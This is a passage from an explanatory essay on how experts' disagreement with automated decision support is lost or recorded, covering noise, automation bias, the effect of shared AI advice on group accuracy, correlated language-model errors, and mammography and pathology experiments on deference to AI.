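# Expert disagreement with automated decision support: whether it is suppressed, and how dissent can be recorded

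## What expert disagreement is and where decision support enters

Decision support is software that gives a recommendation, score or alert to a person who makes the final decision. Radiologists use programs that mark suspicious regions on a scan, airport screeners use programs that flag bags, and some judges and child-protection caseworkers receive a risk score with the file. The person makes the final decision partly because a trained person can sometimes tell that the recommendation is wrong. This helps only if the expert has her own view, keeps it after seeing the recommendation, and uses it in the decision or at least records it.

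In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a hypothetical radiologist who sees nothing of concern in a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, but whose software flags a region as possibly cancerous. Her conclusion before she sees the flag is her first judgement, and the conclusion she signs afterwards is her final judgement. If she signs "normal", that is an override. If she states that she thinks the flag is wrong, that is dissent, whatever she signs.

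Suppose she also knows that the patient had a biopsy two years ago and that the marked region is the scar. The software received only the image, so the biopsy is missing context, meaning a fact relevant to the case that the system did not receive or could not use. The hospital might ask a second radiologist to settle the matter (adjudication), and someone might write down who held which view, when, on what grounds and what came of it (a dissent record). Or the first radiologist might keep her doubts to herself and call the patient back for tests, in which case she would appear on paper to agree with the program. This is silent compliance, which means following a recommendation one disagrees with and leaving no trace of the disagreement.

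She could be mistaken about the scar. When she signs, she cannot know whether she risks over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, or under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

### Why experts disagree

Even without software, two radiologists can disagree about the same mammogram, perhaps because one of them is tired. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as variability in judgements that should be identical. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. *Wherever you look at human judgements, you are likely to find noise*, an excerpt from the book, cites a study of randomly allotted asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Sibony and Sunstein's own summary of *Noise* describes a sentencing study in which the average sentence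 was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

Kahneman explained in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that noise is a statistical phenomenon and that nobody can identify it in a single judgement. A hospital therefore can't tell from one disputed mammogram whether the dispute is noise; it needs many readings of the same images.

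The two radiologists may also disagree because only one of them has read about the biopsy. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory predictions*, model the case where only the experts' information differs. Two experts start from the same probabilities and estimate the chance of the same event A. One has information G and reports X = P(A | G), and the other has information H and reports Y = P(A | H). X and Y can differ even though neither expert has made a mistake. Burdzy and Pal prove a bound on the probability that X and Y differ radically, and conclude that such experts are unlikely to contradict each other outright. So if experts repeatedly do so, different information is probably not the whole explanation.

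Experts can also agree on the facts but weigh the possible harms differently. Suppose two radiologists read an image the same way and both put the chance of cancer, p, at 3%. Let B be the harm of sending home a woman who has cancer and C the harm of recalling a healthy one. Recall is the better choice when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(B + C). A radiologist who considers a missed cancer 49 times as bad as a needless recall has a threshold of 2%, so she recalls the patient. Her colleague considers it 19 times as bad and has a threshold of 5%, so he does not. People can also differ in how they picture the problem, for instance in how they think a sign relates to a disease. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2023) separates such differences from differences in estimates.

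Researchers disagree about whether such differences count as noise. Sibony and Sunstein include them under "pattern noise", the differences in how two judges rank the same cases. They say that pattern noise reflects people's values, preferences and tastes, and that it is often the largest component of noise. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) object in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* that differences in "judgment policy", their research tradition's term for the stable part of a person's judgements, deserve careful examination because they often reflect "the grounds for honest differences of opinion". Their view is better for the study of dissent, because a definition that counts an expert's reasons as error prejudges whether the dissent has merit. It is safer to define noise narrowly, as variation between judgements of the same case that reflects no difference in information or reasons.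 Informative disagreement arises because someone knows, noticed or weighed something that others did not.

Doherty and colleagues also describe a way of pulling the two apart. An expert judges many cases, each described by the same list of cues, and the researcher fits a regression that predicts the judgements from the cues. The multiple correlation R measures how consistently the expert applies a policy. For two experts who judge the same cases, the correlation between their judgements is then roughly

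r ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

where G is the correlation between the two fitted policies. In a study of 16 insurance managers who judged job candidates, R ran from 0.45 to 0.70. Two managers at those extremes who had exactly the same policy (G = 1) would still correlate at only about 0.32, and each might well conclude that the other wanted different things. Doherty and colleagues cite earlier work by Berndt Brehmer to that effect: people who can't find a system in an opponent's judgements start to suspect hidden motives.

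In the laboratory the expert sees only the listed cues, but on a hospital ward she sees more. The method can't account for anything she uses from outside the list, such as the biopsy scar, so its effect ends up in the unexplained remainder and looks like inconsistency.

Suppose two readers in a clinic used to disagree on 10 scans in 100 and, once both see the software's marks, disagree on 4. If the six lost disagreements came from tired or hasty readings, patients are better off. Software can reduce such disagreements because the same inputs should give the same output, as Sibony and Sunstein point out. But if the six were cases like the biopsy, where one reader knew a fact that the program lacked, the clinic has lost what it employs a second reader to provide. The drop from 10 to 4 is the same in both cases, so judging whether it is good or bad requires finding out what the disagreements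 were about.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, make a similar distinction for the people who label data and evaluate AI systems. They argue that only relevant disagreement deserves protection, because not all disagreement improves results. They also reject the idea that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. They discuss how developers build systems, not how experts use them, but the point also applies to mammograms. Whether a tumour is present is an objective question, but one reader may still know the decisive fact.

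When experts disagree because of their values, it is harder to judge whether removing the disagreement is a gain or a loss. Whoever set the program's threshold for marking a region has in effect chosen a ratio between missed cancers and needless recalls. If both radiologists simply follow the marks, the program's figure replaces their 2% and 5%. A hospital may reasonably want one threshold for everybody, but it would do better to choose that threshold knowingly than to accept the program's default.

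Agreement between the radiologist and the program can also be less reassuring than it looks. If the two tend to miss the same cancers, the second opinion adds little to the first. The degree to which judges are wrong on the same cases and in the same direction is called error correlation.

### What an override log leaves out

A hospital that wants to know how often its staff disagree with the software will probably turn to the override log, the list of final decisions that departed from the recommendation. The log records what staff did, but not what they thought. Staff may agree or disagree with a recommendation, and may follow or override it in either case, which gives four possible situations.

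| | Follows the recommendation | Overrides the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Privately agrees** | Agreement | Departure for some other reason, e.g. the patient refuses further tests |
| **Privately disagrees** | Silent compliance, unless the expert states a dissent | Override on the merits |

The log records whether experts followed or overrode each recommendation, but not whether they agreed with it. Suppose it shows 8 overrides in 100 recommendations, and in 2 of the 8 the expert thought the software was right but the patient refused. If experts agreed with all 92 recommendations they followed, they disagreed with the software 6 times. The log would be the same if they had followed 20 of the 92 against their own view, and so disagreed 26 times.

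The "follows" column covers even more cases. A radiologist who follows the software's mark may have already read the scan as suspicious before she saw it. She may have read the scan as normal, looked again at the marked region and changed her mind, which is what the software is for. She may have still thought the scan was normal but followed the mark anyway. Or she may never have formed a first judgement, because the mark was on the screen from the start. Only the third case is silent compliance, and nobody can identify it without some record of what she thought before she saw the mark.

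The closest evidence on that cell comes from aviation. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco whose alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a log of those flights, the pilots would have appeared to agree almost perfectly with the alerting system, even though their actions contradicted their questionnaire answers. This does not establish silent compliance, since the pilots may have forgotten their own rule under pressure instead of doubting the alert and yielding to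 it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People trusted machines too much or too little well before present-day AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an example of each. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the potential benefits.

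Parasuraman and Riley had already named both in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. False alarms multiply when designers ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 mammograms show cancer, and a program marks 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy scans. It will produce 9 correct marks and 99 false ones. A radiologist who learns to dismiss the marks will be right eleven times in twelve, but the other time she will send home a woman with cancer.

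Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, including when the output is wrong. It produces errors of commission, when people follow a wrong directive despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces the research back to a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. In that study, an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the wrong engine, and 75% did, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

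Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick followed in 1999 with what Aviation Today called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students flew simulated flights with 100 events that called for a response. Half the students had a monitoring aid, and the experimenters told them that it could err but the gauges were always accurate. Six times the aid gave no prompt when it should have. Students with the aid missed 41% of those events, compared with 3% for students without it. Six other times the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time.

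The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89% of their responses correct, against 84% for those without it. They also underrated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so their obedience to it wasn't simple overtrust. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly object that the term "over-reliance" hides several distinct causes and so invites remedies that address only some of them. These results come from students doing a button-pressing task, and there is separate evidence on how far trained professionals behave the same way.

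Jovchevski and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong automation bias is the most useful refinement for understanding disagreement. In the weak form, the person never consults the contrary evidence, so no disagreement arises. In the strong form, she knows the evidence but follows the machine anyway because she gives its output more authority. Strong automation bias is close to silent compliance, except that the deferring expert replaces her own answer with the machine's, while the silent complier still thinks the machine is wrong.

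Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and co-workers, describe people who discount or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgement. Discounting good advice can do serious harm. In-Mind cites a study in which experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans with about 60% accuracy and an AI system with 80%. The article also reports that when the system is more accurate than the person, the two together often do worse than the system alone. The same people can show both tendencies. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear-infection diagnosis, the AI misled medical students towards wrong diagnoses, and the students also kept wrong diagnoses of their own when it was right. They scored above the threshold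 for harm on both measures.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. They found that explanations of the AI's output often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias, and can even strengthen misplaced trust, whereas greater effort at verification reduces complacency. They say researchers do not fully understand why over- and under-reliance are both so prevalent. Their review can't show which is more common, because it included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The fluent prose of generative models could plausibly make automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of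 AI in clinical reasoning, reports that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

Most of this research scores people by whether they followed right or wrong advice. This is a sensible measure, but it does not show whether the radiologist who gave way knew about the biopsy or was merely tired. It therefore leaves open whether decision support removes informative disagreement along with the noise and, if so, how to preserve that disagreement without also encouraging experts to reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

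## How shared advice can improve each expert and worsen the group

Many organisations average several experts' estimates or take a vote, and then disagreement can be useful even if nobody resolves it. Suppose three hospital planners predict that 40, 55 and 70 patients will arrive next week, and 50 arrive. The average prediction is 55, which is off by only 5 because the low estimate partly cancels the high one. If software shows all three planners the same forecast, most of them may end up closer to the correct number while their average ends up further away.

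### What an average gains from disagreement

Let t be the true value, xᵢ each person's estimate and x̄ the average of the n estimates. Each person's error has two parts, her distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − t)

Square both sides and average over everybody. The cross term vanishes because the distances from the average sum to zero, and rearranging gives

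(x̄ − t)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

So the squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from the average estimate. For the planners, the average squared individual error is 175 and the diversity is 150, so the squared error of the average estimate is 25.

Now let each planner move halfway towards a machine's estimate.

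| Machine's estimate | Planners' estimates | Individual error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 55, 70 | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| 62 | 51, 58.5, 66 | 109.75 | 37.5 | 72.25 |
| 48 | 44, 51.5, 59 | 39.75 | 37.5 | 2.25 |

With a machine estimate of 62, individual error falls by more than a third, but group error almost triples. The machine's squared error is 144, which is lower than the planners' average squared error of 175, so a planner who can't tell how good her own estimate is has reason to move towards the machine's. But 62 is much less accurate than 55, the average of the three planners' original estimates. With a machine estimate of 48, individual and group error both fall.

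Diversity falls from 150 to 37.5 either way, so the harm depends on the machine's own error, and a hospital can't detect that harm by checking whether its planners disagree less. If the planners move halfway toward the machine's estimate, the group's estimate improves whenever the machine's is between 35 and 55, while average individual error falls across a much wider range, from about 22 to 68.

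A fourth planner who guessed 500 would add a great deal of diversity and ruin the average, so diversity isn't valuable in itself. Noise and real knowledge both add to the spread, and the identity doesn't separate them. The identity matters only when somebody combines the estimates. If a single planner decides alone, the hospital should care about individual error, and a machine estimate of 62 is good advice on average.

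### How many independent opinions a group has

Over many cases, what matters is how far the experts' errors overlap. If n experts are equally accurate and each pair has error correlation r, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

experts with independent errors. Five experts count as 2.8 at r = 0.2 and as 1.5 at r = 0.6. Adding people helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.6, even a thousand experts count as fewer than two.

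Shared advice raises r, the correlation between the experts' errors. Suppose five planners and a machine are equally accurate, with independent errors that each have a variance of 1. If all five planners move halfway to the machine's estimate, each planner's error variance falls to 0.5. But half of that remaining variance comes from the machine's error, which all five now share, so r rises from 0 to 0.5. The five then count as only about 1.7 independent planners, and the error variance of their average rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

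Whether shared advice helps a group depends heavily on the group's size. Under the same assumptions, two planners would gain from the advice, three would break even and any larger group would lose. Real experts share some errors even without shared advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.2, the break-even point moves from three people to six. Shared advice is therefore less of a risk for two radiologists reading the same scan than for a panel of twelve.

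### The loss of "unique human knowledge"

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, used an analytical model, experiments and a simulation to study how AI advice affects "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI does not. They found that with AI advice, people's individual choices became more accurate but also more alike, and their unique knowledge shrank. They compare such people to the Borg, the *Star Trek* cyborgs who perform well but have no individuality.

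The experiments measured how individuals answered. The result for groups comes from the simulation, which used the experimental data and found that groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. This is weaker evidence than the finding on individuals, because the simulation pooled separate answers and can't show what a real panel would do if its members shared what they knew.

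In an invented example, software classifies 80 of 100 scans correctly. A reader without the software gets 70 right: 56 of those 80, and 14 of the 20 that the software gets wrong. Those 14 are her unique knowledge. With the software she gets 76 of the 80 but only 6 of the 20, so her total rises from 70 to 82. If eleven such readers vote and err independently of one another on any given scan, the majority is right on about 92 scans without the software and about 82 with it. With the software, the group does no better than one reader, because most of its members are wrong together on the scans that the software misclassifies.

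The advice gains a single reader 20 scans and loses 8, but it gains the eleven voters about 6 and loses them about 17. In *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making*, Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta (2022) similarly found, using a theoretical model and numerical experiments, that as a crowd grows, wrong advice does more harm relative to the good that correct advice does.

Fügener and colleagues propose personalising the advice as a remedy, and report that this works well for both individuals and crowds. Walzner and colleagues developed a version that withholds more advice from larger crowds. When they tested it on people classifying images, the crowd's accuracy rose. Personalising advice requires predicting which people will do better without it on which cases. Researchers can learn this from images with known answers. A child-protection agency would find it much harder, because it may wait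 years to learn whether a caseworker was right, and sometimes never finds out.

Convergence also occurs in creative work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help led raters to judge writers' stories more creative and enjoyable, but also made the stories more alike. Meincke and colleagues reanalysed a set of toy ideas and found that 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the human ones. These studies support the finding that people converge, but not the claim that groups become less accurate, because stories and toy ideas are not averaged into a group judgment.

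### Correcting the average for the machine's share

An organisation that wants its experts to use the machine can still correct their average afterwards. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, develops a way to do this and identifies two problems. Each expert has good reason to give the machine's forecast some weight, but when all of them do, the average gives it too much. Individual experts may also give the forecast too much or too little weight.

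The procedure compares the average of the experts' initial forecasts with the average of their assisted ones, and then moves ("pivots") the assisted average either towards the initial average or away from it. The three planners can serve as a simplified illustration. Assume that they and the machine are equally accurate in general, with independent errors. The best combination then gives all four estimates equal weight:

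(40 + 55 + 70 + 62) / 4 = 56.75

The assisted average is 58.5, which gives the machine half the weight instead of a quarter. Moving it halfway back towards the initial average of 55 produces 56.75. If the planners had given the machine only a tenth of the weight, their assisted average would have been 55.7, and the correction would have moved it away from 55, towards the machine's estimate. On this one question the initial average is closest to the true answer of 50, but the aim is to be most accurate over many questions.

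The correction requires the initial forecasts because the assisted average alone doesn't show which way to adjust. An average of 58.5 should come down if planners started at 55 and moved halfway to the machine's forecast of 62, but go up if they started at 58.5 and ignored the machine. The workflow must therefore collect first judgements before anyone sees the machine's forecast. In three laboratory experiments, the procedure was at least as accurate as the assisted crowd, the unassisted crowd and the AI alone, and in many cases more accurate.

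An older form of pivoting needs no initial forecasts. Each judge gives her own estimate and guesses the average estimate of her peers. A judge who has only the shared information expects her peers to answer as she does, while one who also has private knowledge expects them to stay closer to the shared information. If f̄ is the average estimate and ḡ the average guess about peers, the gap f̄ − ḡ therefore points away from the shared information. Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed adding this gap to f̄ once. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds it twice, which gives 3f̄ − 2ḡ. He proves that, for large crowds in his model, this is the largest correction of its kind that never has a higher expected squared error than the simple average.

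Rilling's method had a lower error than the simple average in all twelve datasets he tested, which included estimates of calories in pictured food and predictions of basketball results. He points out that the bias from shared information does not shrink as a crowd grows. But none of the datasets involved machine advice, and experts who have all seen the same recommendation may guess their peers' answers differently than the participants in these datasets did.

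### What happened to real forecasters

Experiments with people have not consistently found the loss that Fügener and colleagues simulated. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 online participants six forecasting questions, such as how many commercial flights would operate on a certain day. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Individual error was 24% to 28% lower in the two GPT-4-Turbo groups than in the control group.

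Schoenegger and colleagues used the median answer in each group as the crowd's answer. The crowd's error, in units of the control group's standard deviation, was 0.52 with the good assistant, 0.41 with the biased one and 0.55 in the control group. The biased assistant's crowd had the lowest error only because of one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the errors were 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.28 with the biased one and 0.15 in the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that their data do not convincingly show that such assistants make crowds either worse or better.

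Without the Bitcoin question, the figures fit the pattern of the planners fairly well. The biased assistant lowered average individual error from 0.67 to 0.47 but nearly doubled the crowd's error. When the researchers asked it for forecasts directly, it overestimated all six quantities, by between 13% and 471%, so its users had a shared reason to err upwards. The good assistant made both individuals and the crowd more accurate. But Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the Bitcoin question only after they had seen the data. Their description of the crowd measure could also mean either the error of the median forecast or the median of the individual errors, and we could learn little about a crowd from the second. The results are harder to interpret, too, because the control group also used a model, so the study had no group without AI.

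Spiro looked for an effect outside the laboratory, on the forecasting platform Metaculus. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and checked whether the community's forecasts later moved towards the answers three language models gave. They did, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes. After he controlled for this, the models' remaining influence was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073, p = 0.36), which was not statistically significant. The spread of the forecasts did not shrink detectably either.

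This is only weak evidence that people kept their independence. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, and Spiro notes that such people are the least likely to defer uncritically. The later forecasts were made shortly after 1 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have consulted it regularly. Spiro also measured the pull with newer models than any that forecasters could have used then.

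### Whether different models make different mistakes

Consulting different products does less to keep experts independent if the products make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

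The errors of Spiro's three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. By the formula above, the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of that correlation comes from how he measures error. He subtracts the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, so two forecasters who answered 40% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. His comparison with the correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people is therefore only rough.

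Newer models show the same tendency. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Five small open-weight models had an error correlation of 0.20, which made them equivalent to 2.8 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

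Small models can also share many of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found that errors correlated at 0.83 on average between pairs of models, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. An average correlation can understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that in one test all 15 models in a pool of leading systems were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, more often than their average pairwise correlation would suggest. An expert who consulted several of them on such a question would get only wrong answers.

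Accurate models do not always fail together. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while those of a cluster of other models correlated at 0.90.

Adding less accurate judges can also make a group less accurate, even if their errors are more independent. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with the five small ones, making a group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On one dataset, the group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second dataset, about answer safety, those three had little advantage in accuracy, and the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A hospital that wants a second machine opinion would therefore do well to test both models on its own past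 cases and check which cases each gets wrong, as well as how many.

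## What experts do when they see a recommendation

The three planners moved exactly halfway towards the machine's estimate, whether it was good or bad. Real experts move by different amounts, and the result depends on whether they move further for right advice than for wrong advice. Most experiments on this involve doctors reading medical images. In some, doctors gave up correct readings in large numbers. In others, they mostly kept to their own view, even when the program was more accurate than most of them.

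### Counting changes in both directions

The basic method is to record the first judgement, the recommendation and the final judgement for each case. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends that clinics do this too, and that they examine changes from right to wrong as well as corrections.

On a yes-or-no question, if the first judgement and the recommendation conflict, one of them is right. That gives two rates:

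correction rate = wrong first judgements changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first judgements that met right advice

loss rate = right first judgements changed to match wrong advice ÷ all right first judgements that met wrong advice

A high loss rate means the expert often gives up a correct judgment for wrong advice, which is over-reliance. A low correction rate means the expert often keeps a wrong judgment despite correct advice, which is under-reliance. An expert who could always tell good advice from bad would have a correction rate of 100% and a loss rate of 0%. An expert who gave way in 40% of conflicts, whether or not the advice was right, would score 40% on both.

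A single rate of agreement with the system does not show any of this. Suppose a program classifies 80 of 100 scans correctly. Working without it, two readers each classify 65 of those 80 correctly and 10 of the other 20, for a total of 75. After seeing the program's answers, neither changes an answer that matches the program's.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 75 | 75 |
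| Wrong readings corrected | 10 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Right readings lost | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Final agreement with the program | 85 | 85 |
| Right in the end | 85 | 69 |

After seeing the program's answers, readers A and B each agreed with it on 85 scans, but the program helped A and harmed B. Its influence doesn't explain most of that agreement, since each reader had already agreed with it on 75 scans before seeing its answers.

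Experimenters cannot easily find out what an expert would have concluded alone. If they ask for her first judgement and show the recommendation straight afterwards, she may stick to her answer to seem consistent, or change it only because she looked at the case again. If they wait some weeks so that she forgets the case, her second judgement will differ a little from her first by chance, even without a recommendation.

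Some studies score only the final answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents (doctors in specialist training), counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This rule also counts mistakes that residents would have made without the AI.

### Experts who gave up correct readings

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). As *Augmentation or erosion* describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

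| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are large, but they aren't loss rates, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and nobody knows how the same radiologists would have rated it alone. If the inexperienced readers would have got 60% right unaided, the correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have got 40% right, the correct suggestions raised it by 40 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 20.

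AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 simulation in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with an AI system, and with the same system plus heatmaps of the regions it relied on. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly moved the AI's recommendation by one category, making it wrong but still plausible. The radiologists sometimes saw the recommendation before making their own decision, and sometimes only after a first reading.

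Without heatmaps, radiologists who saw the altered recommendation before making their own reading followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). Those who had already made a first reading abandoned a correct one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). They probably abandoned more than 33.9% of their correct readings, because the 180 seem to include cases they had misread at first. If they were right at first on about 86% of these cases, as they were on the unaltered ones, they abandoned about 39% of their correct readings.

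The least experienced radiologists followed the altered advice in 41.7% of readings (25 of 60) when they saw it first, compared with 30.0% (18 of 60) for the most experienced. Each group had only two radiologists, so much of the gap may be due to individual differences. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be. The researchers treat the study as a demonstration that radiologists make such errors and that the errors can be reduced, not as an estimate of how common they are in screening.

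An AI can mislead experts by failing to mark a cancer, as well as by marking something wrongly. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% unaided and 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer, according to a study published in July 2026 and covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports only 14 such cases in a set of 60 mammograms.

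The same study tracked the radiologists' eyes and found that they fixated less and looked for a shorter time on cases the AI had missed. Some may have had no contrary view to suppress because they hadn't looked closely enough to form one. This is the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, and a rule encouraging experts to speak up would not address it.

Pathologists deferred less often in the experiment reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the help of a real AI model. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The experts switched to the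 AI's side of that threshold in only 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, correcting a mistake in 29 and giving up a correct answer in 38.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 losses as an automation bias rate of 7% of all 560 estimates. The loss rate must be higher, because its denominator excludes estimates where the expert was wrong at first or the AI was right. Some of the 38 may also have little to do with the AI. Experts' estimates vary a lot on this task, and a second estimate that became wrong by chance would count as a loss if the AI was wrong about that image. Chance would inflate the 29 corrections in the same way. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much chance inflated both counts.

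In the same experiment, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time pressure. This is consistent with losses outnumbering corrections, because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the true figure is 30%, the expert first estimates 45%, the AI's estimate is 20%, and she settles on 24%. Her error falls from 15 points to 6, but her estimate moves to the wrong side of the 25% threshold.

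The experts had only 10 seconds for half of the images. To measure how far they moved towards the AI, Rosbach and colleagues used

w = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

which is 0 for an expert who stays put and 1 for one who adopts the AI's figure. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. Experts lost a correct answer equally often in both conditions, 19 times in 280, but with the countdown their average error on those images was 28 points instead of 19. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also a pathology study, likewise found greater reliance under time pressure, and concluded that automation bias was not the predominant bias in AI-assisted decisions.

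An average of 0.49 doesn't quite mean that the experts moved halfway toward the AI's estimate. The formula ignores direction, so an expert who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and ends at 15% scores 0.17, although she moved away from the advice. The readings were two weeks apart, so ordinary inconsistency will raise the score.

The counts also don't show why an expert changed her answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* recorded residents' reasons for revising their readings of mammograms. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between seeing something in the AI's output that they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A table of first and final judgements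 doesn't distinguish a resident who spotted an overlooked lesion from one who simply trusted the AI, even though the second learned nothing about the patient beyond the AI's output.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The most thorough evidence for the opposite error comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had received.

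The experiment had three versions, because each way of comparing readings has a weakness. In one, no radiologist saw the same patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. The main results were similar in all three.

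The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better to copy it. When they could see its probabilities, the average gap between their figures and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. This modest gain is direct evidence that missing context has value.

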